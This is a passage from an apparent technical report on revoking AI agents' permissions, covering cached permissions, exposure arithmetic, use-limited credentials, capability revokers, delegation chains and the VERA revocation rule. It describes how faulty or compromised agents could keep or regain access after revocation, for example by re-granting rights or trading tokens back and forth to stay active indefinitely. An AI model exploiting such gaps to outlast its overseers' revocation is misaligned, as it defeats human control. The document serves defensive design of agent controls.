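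The operator can also make cuts easy to reverse. If a clerk can restore a sound agent's spending within minutes and a wrongful cut costs only $20, the threshold for cutting access falls to 0.4%, though staff will see more interruptions. The operator also needs an approved way to overrule the detector. Under a risk-budget system, a manager could let the agent continue, with the excess risk deducted from a limited budget and the decision recorded. This gives staff an alternative to disabling the control, but only while someone is on duty. For overnight runs, the operator has to accept that some payments will wait until morning.

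## Cached permissions and the number of actions that get through

A company's decision to cut an agent's access takes effect only when the enforcement points stop relying on cached permissions. A cached permission is a stored copy of an earlier decision, which software reuses instead of checking again. The purchasing agent's requests can depend on several of these copies at once.

### Where systems store copies of a permission

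| Location | What it stores | When the copy becomes current again |
|---|---|---|
| The token | the scopes and roles at the time of issue | when the agent gets a new token |
| The resource server | recent answers about a token's status, or a copy of the access policy | when the stored answer expires or an update arrives |
| A gateway or tool server | the rights that someone has delegated to the agent | when it receives the change and applies it |
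| A replicated policy store | access lists, copied to several data centers | when the change reaches the copy that answers the question |

The delays add up when one copy comes from another. If a policy store's local replica is 10 seconds behind and a gateway keeps each answer for 60 seconds, the gateway can apply a permission 70 seconds after it was withdrawn. The purchasing agent could make 140 calls in that time.

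Separate checks on the same request have the opposite effect, because any one of them can stop it. An agent with an hour-long token loses access after at most 70 seconds if all its calls pass through that gateway. If it can reach the ledger server by another route, it may keep access for the full hour.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a change reaches only some of the copies. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four tool gateways. Both receivers stored and acknowledged the message, but a firewall rule blocked one of them from reaching its gateways. The test sent 225 calls in total, 112 of them to those four gateways, which accepted them all. Every accepted call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions.

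The researchers chose which gateways to block, so the 50% share doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. But Keycloak received the same acknowledgment whether or not the gateways had started refusing calls.

In another test, an agent chose its own calls while working on file and database tasks, and the researchers revoked its access after the first call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 calls the agent then attempted in 20 runs. When they didn't, the agent made 344 further calls and 145 changes. The refusals also seem to have reduced the number of attempts, presumably because the agent gave up. The test used only one model and ten tasks, so other agents might persist longer.

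Liu and colleagues propose that each gateway send a receipt after applying a revocation, and that operators of high-impact agents could pause new calls until every receipt arrives. A second path for updates also helped in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. With 20% suppression of the normal path, 0.9 outdated calls per gateway got through when notices were backed by an independent repair path, compared with 51 when gateways regularly checked a log instead. At 50% suppression, the repair path kept the number below two but needed more messages than the researchers had allowed for.

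### Zanzibar: old permissions and new content

Google keeps the access lists for services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube in one system, Zanzibar, with copies in more than 30 locations. Most checks use a nearby copy, which may be a few seconds out of date. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) call the danger this creates the "new enemy" problem.

Suppose the finance director removes the purchasing agent from a contract's access list at 9:00:00, and at 9:00:05 a colleague adds the highest price the company would accept. If a server checks the agent's next request against a copy of the access list from 8:59:58, the agent can read the price. A few more seconds of access to the earlier text would do little harm because the agent could already read it, but the colleague may have relied on the agent's removal when adding the price.

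Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. A zookie records a time and, unlike an access token, grants no rights.

1. Before saving the price, the document service asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may edit the contract. Zanzibar checks its latest data and returns a zookie with the time of that check.
2. The document service stores the zookie together with the new text.
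3. When the agent asks for the contract, the document service sends the zookie with its permission check. Zanzibar must then use access lists at least as recent as the zookie. These include the removal at 9:00:00, so the service refuses the agent.

The method also works when the changes affect different lists, such as when someone moves new documents into a folder after the agent has lost access to it. It relies on Spanner, the Google database where Zanzibar stores its data, to give events in different data centers timestamps that match their causal order.

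A zookie protects the content saved with it but doesn't guarantee immediate revocation. The agent may still be able to read last month's invoices until its removal reaches the local copy. Pang and colleagues don't give the usual age of that copy, but they report that Zanzibar can usually answer a request locally if its zookie is more than ten seconds old. This suggests a delay of around ten seconds, or 20 calls for the purchasing agent.

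Writing is safer than reading in this respect, because Zanzibar checks modifications against its latest data. A ledger server that treated every new entry as a modification could refuse the agent's first entry after the removal. Google can run such checks partly because few requests need recent data. Checks that accept data more than ten seconds old outnumber those that need newer data by about a hundred to one. An agent that writes to a ledger all night would need fresh checks far more often. AuthZed, which develops authorization software, says companies outside Google can use a similar method in SpiceDB, an open-source system modeled on Zanzibar.

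### Exposure is rate multiplied by latency

For an agent that works at a steady rate,

```
exposure = calls per second × revocation latency in seconds
```

The table applies this to the purchasing agent, using delays from Microsoft's system and from ordinary tokens.

| Latency | Where it can occur | Calls accepted at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | upper end of the usual range for SharePoint Online and Teams | 80 |
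| 5 minutes | Exchange Online | 600 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's stated limit for critical events | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | an hour-long token that the agent has just received | 7,200 |
| 28 hours | Microsoft's longest-lived access tokens | 201,600 |

If a company withdraws only an agent's right to spend, it should count only the payment calls that get through. If one in every 20 calls is a payment, an agent making two calls per second will make 90 payments in the 15 minutes before the withdrawal takes effect.

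The calls that get through after a revocation add up across enforcement points. Suppose the invoice and ledger servers together receive 1.9 calls a second and start refusing them after ten seconds, while the payment server receives one call every ten seconds and takes five minutes to start refusing them. The agent gets 19 calls through at the invoice and ledger servers and makes 30 payments, for a total of 49 calls.

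A company can measure latency in a test, but it can't be sure how fast a faulty agent will act. The agent might repeat a call in a loop without waiting for the language model, or start ten sub-agents that each make two calls a second. Those sub-agents would raise the number of calls in 40 seconds from 80 to at least 800.

### Four ways to limit exposure

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revocation to a familiar problem in computer hardware. Each processor core keeps copies of values from shared memory, and when one core changes a value, the others have to stop using their old copies. In this comparison, a permission is the shared value, a revocation is the change, and the agents' tokens are the copies.

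Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, uses this comparison to analyze four strategies. In the formulas, v is the number of operations per unit of time and d is the network delay.

| Strategy | What ends the agent's access | Most operations after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | the authority sends a message at once | v × d |
| Periodic checks | the agent's software asks again at intervals of c | v × (d + c) |
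| Timed lease | the credential expires after time T | v × T |
| Limited uses | the credential expires after n operations | n |

The exposure formula gives the limits for the first three strategies, with a different latency for each. The limit for the fourth doesn't depend on the agent's speed, though a faster agent reaches it sooner. If the agent has used k of its n operations when the authority revokes the right, it can perform only n − k more before it has to ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses.

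As with token lifetimes, the average exposure is about half the maximum, and a smaller n means more renewals. Renewals equal 2% of operations when n = 50 and 10% when n = 10. Parakhin credits South with the idea of limiting credentials by number of uses and contributes a formal model of it.

### The simulation results

Parakhin tested the strategies in a simulator that advances in steps called ticks. In one scenario, a single agent copies sales records at 100 operations a tick and loses its permission at the start. In the banking scenario, the authority revokes a permission that has passed down a three-level chain of payment agents, each of which acts in about half the ticks.

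| Strategy | Sales: setting | Sales: unauthorized operations | Banking: setting | Banking: unauthorized operations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 5-tick delay | 500 | 10-tick delay | 14.9 |
| Periodic checks | every 23 ticks | 2,400 | every 40 ticks | 35.3 |
| Timed lease | 60 ticks | 6,000 | 120 ticks | 29.9 |
| Limited uses | 50 operations | 50 | 60 operations | 32.3 |

Limited uses give by far the best result in the sales scenario but come third in the banking scenario. Much of this difference comes from slower agents and the timing of the revocation. In the banking scenario, revocation happens at tick 100, when the lease has only 20 ticks left. The results imply that the chain performs about 1.5 operations a tick, so a revocation just after the lease began would have allowed about 180 operations instead of 30.

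The timing of the revocation also seems to favor the use limit. An agent that acts in half of the ticks has used about 50 of its 60 operations by tick 100. Three agents with ten left each can perform 30 more, close to the reported average of 32.3. The limit of 60 applies to each agent's credential separately, so the three could have performed up to 180 in total. A revocation at another time might well have changed the ranking.

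In a third scenario, a monitor revokes access automatically after agents start to work unusually fast. Periodic checks allow 10.8 operations on average, compared with 16.0 for limited uses, 108 for immediate notice and 2,951 for a timed lease. Periodic checks allow fewer operations than immediate notice because the notice takes ten ticks to arrive, while the next check happens to come within about two. Parakhin emphasizes that limited uses allow 184 times fewer operations than the lease. But the lease lasts 3,000 ticks and the simulation stops after 300, so that factor depends on when the simulation ends.

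Parakhin says the sales results confirm the formulas because the predicted and observed numbers match exactly. However, the simulated agent performs exactly 100 operations in every tick, and all ten runs of each strategy give the same result. The match confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how quickly real notices arrive or whether real servers act on them.

The match for periodic checks also depends on a network delay that differs from the scenario's. The scenario sets the delay at 5 ticks, which gives a limit of 2,800 operations, while Parakhin's comparison uses 1 tick, which gives 2,400. The observed number is still within the higher limit but doesn't match it exactly.

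### Limited uses and short leases

In the sales scenario, the agent performs 100 operations a tick, so a credential limited to 50 operations allows 1/120 as many as a 60-tick lease. A lease of half a tick would also allow 50 operations, and the agent would have to renew it just as often. In general, for an agent that performs v operations per unit of time, a lease of length n/v has the same limit as a credential for n operations. For the purchasing agent, a 50-call credential is equivalent to a 25-second token.

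The two credentials differ only when the agent's speed changes. If a fault makes the purchasing agent a hundred times faster, it can make 5,000 calls with the 25-second token but only 50 with the use-limited one. If the agent slows to one call a minute, its 50 calls last 50 minutes. With only a use limit, an unused credential would stay valid indefinitely and a thief could find it months later, so it also needs an expiry time.

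A rate limit can also protect against a sudden increase in speed. If the payment server accepts at most five calls a second from one agent, a 60-second token allows no more than 300 calls, however fast the agent tries to go. A rate limit alone would slow the agent down but leave it with its old credential, as Parakhin objects, but the expiry time ends the access. Parakhin's argument therefore doesn't fully support the advice that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials.

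### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent's own software keeps the count and requests a new credential when it reaches zero. A compromised agent could ignore the count, so a real system should keep it at the resource server or at a gateway that the agent can't bypass.

The count must also include uses of every copy of the credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has an API key can use it, and that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. Ordinary access tokens have the same weakness. If an attacker copies a 50-use token to two other machines and each machine keeps its own count, the three copies allow 150 calls.

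A single ledger server can store the number of uses left on each token and subtract one at every call. If the company runs five copies of the server, they need a shared count. As with a budget shared by parallel runs, the system has to reserve a use before it accepts a call. Zhou and Zhang explain that checking and reserving must be one indivisible step. Every call then requires a message to the shared store, which removes much of the advantage over asking the authorization server each time.

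The company could avoid the shared store by giving each of the five servers ten of the 50 uses. The total would stay at 50, but the agent might run out at one server while another had uses left.

Retries make counting harder. When a call times out, it may be unclear whether the server carried it out. If every attempt carries the same identifier, the server can recognize a repeated request. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching to another tool, so the new attempt may not match the old one. Counting every attempt is safer for limiting exposure because the agent can't exceed the limit, though it may use up its credential early.

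### The limit counts operations, not losses

The company might lose nothing from 50 invoice reads but would lose $250,000 from 50 payments of $5,000. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit, and that revocation doesn't remove what an agent has already read. The company can choose a smaller n for payments, but a single payment could still be very large.

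One operation can also lead to many others. If the purchasing agent schedules a batch of 1,000 payments with one call, the server counts one use. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that expiry and revocation work when the issuer controls every use, but a service may complete an accepted operation without checking the token again.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a limit on cost instead. The language model can't access the payment system directly and can only propose an action. Separate software, the executor, carries out the action if it receives a token for exactly that action. The token contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the action, an expiry time, a reference to a budget entry and a ceiling on the reserve the company must hold against a loss. If the relevant circumstances have changed or the reserve would exceed the ceiling, the executor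 can't use the token. The system then has to calculate a new price, choose a safer action or ask for help.

A thief who copied such a token could use it only for the approved action. The design still depends on a good estimate of the possible loss. Every action also needs its own token, so the design avoids little or no checking.

### Checking every request

A company can avoid cached permissions by checking each request with the authorization service as it arrives, which is similar to using a single-use credential. After a decision to revoke access, the agent could complete at most a call that had passed its check just before the decision. But the authorization service has to use current data, since an outdated copy would let later calls through even if the payment or ledger server checked every one.

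Zanzibar reports how much delay such checks add. At the slowest point in a week in December 2018, half of the checks finished within about 3 milliseconds, 95% within 11, 99% within 20 and 99.9% within 93. These checks accepted data more than ten seconds old. Checks that need newer data are slower because they often require a round trip to another region.

For an agent that makes a call every 500 milliseconds, a 3-millisecond check adds less than 1%. However, a single call can require many checks. If the agent searches 100 invoices with separate access lists, the search has to wait for the slowest check. If the check times are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one takes longer than 20 milliseconds.

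Judging by Google's figures, a large company could probably check every call, despite Microsoft's objection that this wouldn't scale. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar handles more than 10 million queries a second on more than 10,000 servers, or about 1,000 per server. At that rate, the 20,000 calls a second from 10,000 purchasing agents would need about 20 servers, plus spare capacity. The comparison is rough because Zanzibar saves work by reusing recent results and accepting slightly old data.

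Availability is a more serious problem. If the payment server and the authorization service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, they are both available at once only 99.8% of the time. The authorization service is down for about 43 minutes a month, during which the purchasing agent would normally make about 5,200 calls.

Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, or less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. Few companies are likely to match that. Google's definition of availability is also generous for this purpose, since it counts an answer as successful if it arrives within 5 seconds, or within 15 seconds when the check needs recent data.

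The table compares the main options for a purchasing agent that makes two calls a second and uses one token.

| Method | Longest exposure | Requests to the authorization service per hour | If that service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long token | 7,200 calls | 1 | the agent continues until the token expires |
| Hour-long token with notices that take 40 seconds | 80 calls if the notice arrives | 1, plus a message for each revocation | the agent continues until the token expires, but may miss a revocation |
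| Credential for 50 calls | 50 calls | 144 | the agent stops within 25 seconds |
| Current check on every call | about 1 call | 7,200 | the agent stops at once if the resource server fails closed |

If one call in 20 is a payment, checking only the payments takes 360 requests an hour instead of 7,200. An hour-long token with notices is probably enough for reading invoices. Ledger entries fall between payments and invoice reads, since staff can correct a wrong entry but may need hours to find 7,200 of them. A credential limited to 50 calls would suit ledger entries if the ledger server can count the calls.

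## Taking back rights that have been passed on

A company can revoke credentials it knows about. But the purchasing agent passes some of its work to a sub-agent, which needs its own credential and may pass part of the task to a third agent. If agents can pass on access without approval, the company may not know which agents have it.

Operating system designers met this problem in the 1970s while working with capabilities. A capability is a credential that gives any program that holds it the right to act on a named object. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) describes systems in which programs can freely copy their capabilities and give them to other programs. An owner who wants to take back access has no central list of the copies. Redell expected computing to become a public utility in which people would rent programs and data to each other, sometimes through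 several intermediaries, and a renter might pay late. He therefore looked for a design that allowed both free copying and later revocation.

### Switching off an intermediary

An owner can keep control of an object by giving out access to an intermediary instead. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains this with a pair of linked objects, a forwarder and a revoker. This could work as follows for the purchasing agent's sub-agent.

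1. The company's gateway holds the capability for the invoice store and creates a forwarder and a revoker.
2. The gateway gives the forwarder to the sub-agent and keeps the revoker.
3. The sub-agent sends its requests to the forwarder, which passes them through the revoker to the invoice store.
4. To withdraw access, the gateway tells the revoker to stop. The revoker drops its link to the invoice store, and the forwarder becomes useless.

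If the sub-agent has since given its access to ten other agents, they have only the forwarder, so the fourth step cuts them off too. The gateway doesn't need to track them. Miller and colleagues credit Redell with describing this method in 1974.

They use it to answer a common claim that capability systems can't revoke access. The claim has some basis, since only the holder of a capability can remove it. After the fourth step, though, the sub-agent still has the forwarder but can no longer use it to access anything.

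This reply assumes a system that keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data and lets one object stand in for another. Miller and colleagues accept that the claim is true if capabilities work like keys that anyone can copy and that open a lock directly. Most access tokens resemble such keys, because they are strings that a resource server accepts from anyone who presents them. A company can still put a gateway between its agents and the ledger server. It gives the agents tokens that only the gateway accepts, and the gateway keeps the token for the ledger server. In 2003 Miller and colleagues had not heard of anyone doing this with SPKI, a system of signed certificates, and weren't sure it would be practical. Tool gateways now make it fairly easy. In the mailing-list discussion *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) calls such intermediaries caretakers and considers them an option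 for any capability system.

The intermediary has to carry all the traffic. If the invoice store replies with a direct download link, the sub-agent can keep using the link after the gateway stops forwarding requests. The company, not the purchasing agent, should control the revoker, because a faulty agent may not use it.

Each intermediary adds a step to every request. Some capability systems avoid most of this extra work by caching the route through the intermediaries, but they have to clear the cached route when someone revokes access.

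### Recursive revocation with timestamps

A system can also record every grant and work out after a revocation who should lose access. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes such a method, designed for System R, an experimental database at IBM. The database stores who granted each right to whom, and when. After a revocation, everyone should have the rights they would have had if the revoked grant had never happened.

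Suppose that two owners can each grant the right to write to the ledger. A is the purchasing agent and B is its sub-agent.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | the first owner grants the right to A |
| 20 | A passes the right to B |
| 30 | the second owner grants the same right to A |
| 40 | the first owner revokes A's right |

A still has the second owner's grant, so it keeps the right. B loses the right because, without the first owner's grant, A would have had nothing to pass on at time 20.

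The database looks up the earliest remaining grant to A, which dates from time 30, and deletes everything A passed on before then. It repeats the procedure for B and for anyone B passed the right to. If the second owner had granted A the right at time 15 instead of 30, B would have kept it.

The rule protects the second owner, who may not have known about B when granting the right to A. But if A still has permission to pass the right on, A can grant it to B again at time 41. A person might take days to notice that a colleague had lost access, whereas an agent could repeat the grant within a second. For agents, the rule therefore gives lasting protection only if the authorization server checks whether B should have the right before accepting the new grant.

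The record also has to include grants that nobody currently relies on. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves this with two small cases. In both, an owner has granted a right to agents P, Q and V, but in the first, Q has also granted it to P. The owner then revokes its grants to V and P, and P then tries to grant the right to V.

In the first case, P still has authority through Q, so the new grant is valid. In the second, P has lost its authority and can't grant anything. Yet V's original path came directly from the owner in both cases. A ledger server that receives only a proof of V's current path can check the present call, but it can't determine who will have access after later changes.

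### Hagström's three dimensions of revocation

The right result also depends on why the owner is revoking access. *Revocations – a Classification* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes three choices.

| Dimension | Question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | What happens to rights the holder has passed on? | local: they remain, and the revoker becomes their grantor | global: they go too |
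| Dominance | What happens if the holder has the same right from someone else? | weak: the other grant remains | strong: it goes too, if its grantor's authority depends on the revoker |
| Resilience | Can a later grant restore the right? | deletion: yes | negative permission: no, as long as the prohibition stands |

The options combine into eight kinds of revocation. Griffiths and Wade's method is global, weak and based on deletion. In the first *ResidualAuth* case, a strong revocation of P's right would also have removed the grant Q made, because Q's authority came from the same owner.

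People often want local revocation rather than global revocation. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Access control use cases* argues that the most common case is a fired employee, where the organization wants to remove that person's access without revoking everything they ever delegated. If the purchasing manager leaves, the company probably wants the purchasing agent and its sub-agents to finish the month's invoices under a new manager.

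If an attacker takes over the purchasing agent, however, the company should stop the agents that the purchasing agent delegated rights to, since the attacker may control them as well. The company should also add a negative permission, which explicitly denies the right, because otherwise another agent could grant it again.

### OAuth token exchange

In OAuth, an agent can get a token for a sub-agent through token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines.

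1. The purchasing agent sends its own token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one, for example to read one supplier's invoices.
2. The authorization server checks the token and the company's rules, and decides what the new token will permit.
3. It issues a token that names the purchasing manager as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor. The token can also list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor.
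4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the invoice server.

The authorization server takes part in every hop, so it can record each one and refuse any further exchange. South writes that this centralizes policy and simplifies revocation but adds latency, since each delegation needs a request to the server.

RFC 8693 treats a token exchange as a one-time event that does not closely link the new token to the old one. Whether revoking the purchasing agent's token also revokes the sub-agent's depends on how the company built its authorization server. If the sub-agent's token is self-contained, notice of the revocation also has to reach the invoice server.

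Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors listed in a token are for information only, and a resource server must base its decision on the current actor. The invoice server could therefore accept a call from the sub-agent even though the token lists a purchasing agent that the company has blocked.

Token exchange also doesn't ensure that rights narrow at each hop. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that it records the chain of actors but doesn't have the infrastructure calculate and enforce a reduction. Unless the company's own rules require a narrower token, the sub-agent could receive all the purchasing agent's rights.

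### Narrowing a token offline: Macaroons and Biscuit

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a token's rights without contacting the issuer. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that calculates a signature from a key and a text, but nobody can work back from the signature to the key.

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "token 42")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "invoice store, read only")
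s2 = HMAC(s1, "supplier 17, until 10:05")
```

The issuer gives the purchasing agent the first two texts and the signature s1. To pass on a narrower right, the agent adds the third text, uses s1 as the key to calculate s2, and gives the sub-agent the three texts and s2. The sub-agent can add further conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the limit to one supplier because it doesn't have s1. The invoice server has the root key, so it can recalculate the chain and check every condition.

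A server with the root key could also create tokens, so Macaroons best suit services run by one organization. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of conditions contains the public key for checking the next block, and the holder receives the matching private key to add that block. A supplier's server needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain.

Agent designers have started to use these formats. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that chooses an agent's scopes based on the meaning of its task and narrows them with Macaroons.

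| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a right | requires the authorization server | works offline | works offline |
| Issuer's record of the new holder | created at the exchange | none | none |
| Key needed to check a token | the authorization server's public key, if the token is self-contained | the secret root key | the issuer's public key |
| Revoking the whole chain | the authorization server revokes every token it has linked to the first | servers refuse the first token's identifier | servers refuse the first block's identifier |

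A server can check tokens online even if their holders narrow them offline. Every Macaroon derived from token 42 contains that token's identifier, so a server that checks the identifier against a revocation list before accepting a call can refuse all of them with one entry, and the company doesn't have to find the copies. Biscuit gives each block its own identifier, so a server can refuse one branch of a chain and everything derived from it while accepting the rest.

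A Macaroon can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose the company's revocation service issues confirmations that last one minute. If it stops issuing them for token 42, all tokens derived from that token fail within a minute. The sub-agent can't remove this condition or the others. However, every holder has to request a new confirmation each minute, so the chain depends on that service being available.

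### Why South calls the problem largely unsolved

South describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved. If a user revokes the purchasing agent's access, there is no clear, immediate way to extend the revocation to offline tokens further down the chain, which their holders may already have passed on.

Servers can use the identifiers in Macaroons and Biscuit to recognize which tokens a revocation covers, but getting the revocation to the right servers is harder. With token exchange, the authorization server issues each new token for a known audience. With offline narrowing, the issuer may not know which servers the sub-agent will contact. The company would have to notify every server that accepts its tokens, including those at its suppliers, or each server would have to check for revocation before accepting a token.

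South expects standards for event messages to help, including the Shared Signals Framework and OpenID Provider Commands. With OpenID Provider Commands, an identity provider can directly instruct another service to end a particular user account's session. But a sub-agent that received its token offline may have no account at that service, so South also recommends use-limited credentials.

An agent can also regain access after a successful revocation. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, and could use them to do this. If the company doesn't intend to restart an agent, it should delete the agent and tell every connected service to remove the agent from its access lists.

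Subramanian and Sengupta propose checking the chain whenever a service receives a token. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent permission to reserve seats worth up to $1,500, but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones with the exact amounts to spend. The user can stop everything by revoking Atlas's token, because a booking service that follows the chain back will find that the first grant is no longer valid.

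This also works if the agents belong to different companies, provided the booking service can reach whoever keeps the status of each grant. If three grants depend on three separate status services, each available 99.9% of the time, all three are available together only 99.7% of the time. Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal includes no measurements of how quickly a revocation takes effect.

Following the chain shows that each grant is narrower than the last, but not whether several grants together are too large. If Atlas gave four sub-agents $5,000 each, every chain would pass because no sub-agent has more than Atlas, but together they could spend $20,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for groups of agents, therefore requires that the combined budgets of all sub-agents running at once not exceed what their parent has left.

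### How delay grows with the length of a chain

Without a status check, a chain ends only when its tokens expire. How long that takes depends on whether a new token can outlive the one it came from. Suppose tokens last five minutes, and the company decides to stop the chain just after the purchasing agent gets a token at 9:00. The company then refuses to renew that agent's access, but the authorization server still accepts any unexpired token for an exchange.

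| Token | Expiry if each token gets a full new life | Expiry if no token can outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's, issued at 9:00 | 9:05 | 9:05 |
| Sub-agent's, exchanged as late as possible | just before 9:10 | 9:05 |
| Third agent's, exchanged as late as possible | just before 9:15 | 9:05 |

If each hop issues a token with a full five-minute lifetime, the chain can continue for almost 15 minutes. If no token can outlive its parent, the chain ends after 5 minutes, however many hops there are. If all three agents already have tokens at 9:00 and each makes two calls a second, they can make up to 3,600 calls with full lifetimes, or 1,800 if no token can outlive its parent.

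In a chain of n tokens with lifetime L, the longest delay before revocation takes effect is nL if each exchange starts a full new lifetime, and L if each new token keeps the original expiry time. Carleton's 65-minute delay arises in the same way, because a five-minute statement can be exchanged for an hour-long token just before the statement expires.

The first case gets worse if nothing limits n. Two faulty sub-agents could exchange tokens back and forth, each time just before expiry, and keep their access indefinitely. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines a type of delegation for agents that limits a chain to a fixed length K. With five-minute tokens, a limit of three restores the maximum of 15 minutes. The authorization server has to count hops itself, because a faulty agent could report too few.

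*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* sets the stricter rule that a delegation can't end later than its parent. This can interrupt legitimate work. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent four minutes into its own five-minute token, the sub-agent's token lasts only one minute. The sub-agent then needs a new token each time the purchasing agent renews its own, and a long task fails if the purchasing agent stops first. A company could reduce the interruptions by giving the purchasing agent an hour-long token and its sub-agents five-minute ones, but the purchasing agent could then keep its access for up to an hour. Where the parent's token is short, the better solution is probably for the authorization server to check the original grant at every exchange. In the example, the server would refuse every exchange after 9:00, so the last token would expire by about 9:05, and no sub-agent's token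 would have to be shortened.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also calls for each delegation to specify the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect. An operator could use this figure to decide how deep a delegation chain may go. For high-risk rights, the paper recommends short-lived grants and online checks, since a disconnected agent can't receive a revocation.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, heartbeat-bound credentials, which require periodic proof that a sub-agent's parent is still active. When the proofs stop, the credentials further down the hierarchy stop working too. This limits how long a sub-agent can continue after its parent has lost access, but the limit depends on assumptions about timing and who holds the keys. A crash or network failure at the parent could also stop sub-agents whose access nobody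 meant to revoke.

### VERA: agents with more than one source of authority

The calculation above assumes that each agent gets its authority from only one other agent. But the purchasing agent and a bookkeeping agent might both delegate to the same invoice reader, which uses a translation agent. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, the invoice reader should still be able to work for the bookkeeping agent.

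Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They represent agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, between two agents. An agent has authority if at least one valid path leads to it from a root, such as the company. If the company revokes an edge e in the graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
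```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root by a path from that root, and the backslash means "without". The system lists all the agents with authority, removes the edge and makes the list again. Agents on only the first list lose their access.

In the example, the invoice reader and the translation agent are on both lists, so neither loses authority. A simple cascade, which cancels everything below the revoked delegation, would stop both agents and interrupt the bookkeeping.

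Revocation can also reach too few agents. Suppose the invoice reader depends only on the purchasing agent, and the translation agent belongs to another company. If the first company's system can follow delegations only within its own domain, it will stop the invoice reader but miss the translation agent, even though VERA's rule covers both.

Revocations made at the same time need to be calculated together. If the company withdraws the delegations from the purchasing agent and the bookkeeping agent together, calculating each revocation separately removes no agents, because each calculation leaves the other path in place. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested 39,991 sets of two to four revoked edges in randomly generated graphs. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The same error could easily occur during an incident, when an administrator revokes many delegations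 in quick succession.

VERA gives a different result from Griffiths and Wade in the timed example. After the first owner revokes the right at time 40, a path still leads from the second owner through A to B, so B keeps the right. VERA checks whether each delegation on the path is signed and unrevoked, but not whether A had received the second owner's grant before it delegated to B. This avoids interrupting B's work, but the second owner may be authorizing an agent without knowing it.

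### How Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA

In their main test, Liu, Yu and Jiang used LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent workflows. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, recorded the delegations and then simulated revoking them.

| Method | Correct results in 1,960 withdrawals | Shared agents preserved in 320 cases with another valid path |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 |
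| Simple cascade | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cascade within one domain | 49.0% | not reported separately |

The cascade within one domain missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another domain.

VERA's perfect score shows only that the software applies its own rule properly, because the test counts a result as correct if it matches that rule. The test also shows that simpler methods often give different results. The sample is smaller than the totals suggest. If the 20 repetitions always produced the same delegations, the 320 cases represent only 16 different ones. Liu, Yu and Jiang therefore base their claims about the shape of workflows on the 25 combinations, 13 of which contained an agent with more than one parent.

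They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 graphs, 31 of which contained an agent or step with several parents. Shared agents therefore seem common, although the code shows possible connections and not actual grants of authority. VERA's rule requires a graph without loops, so they could test only 18 of the 47. In those, a simple cascade gave a different result from VERA for about 55% of edges.

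A server can check VERA's result without asking a central service. The parent's organization signs each delegation, and the child's organization signs a list of all the delegations the child has accepted. Without that list, an attacker could hide a surviving path and make a legitimate agent appear to have lost its authority. In a test of this attack, VERA rejected all 40 attempts.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating which agents lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, but checking the signatures in the proof took 464 milliseconds. A server does this once when it receives a revocation, not at every call. At two calls a second, the purchasing agent could make about one more call during the check.

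Liu, Yu and Jiang leave the delivery of revocations out of scope. A server calculates the correct result from the revocations it has received, but if one doesn't arrive, the old access stays in place. VERA therefore determines which agents should lose access but doesn't solve South's problem of getting revocations to every server in time.

The rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. Some companies require two of three managers to approve a delegation, which *Overlaying Governance* calls group delegation. If only two managers approved and one approval is lost, the agent should lose its right even though a path from the other manager remains. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that such policies need a different formula.

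Preserving an agent's other access paths is a mistake if the agent itself is faulty. If an attacker takes control of the invoice reader and the company withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation, VERA would correctly leave the invoice reader with access through the bookkeeping agent, and the attacker could use that access. The company should revoke all of the invoice reader's access. An administrator's tool therefore needs separate commands for withdrawing a single delegation and for revoking all of an agent's access.

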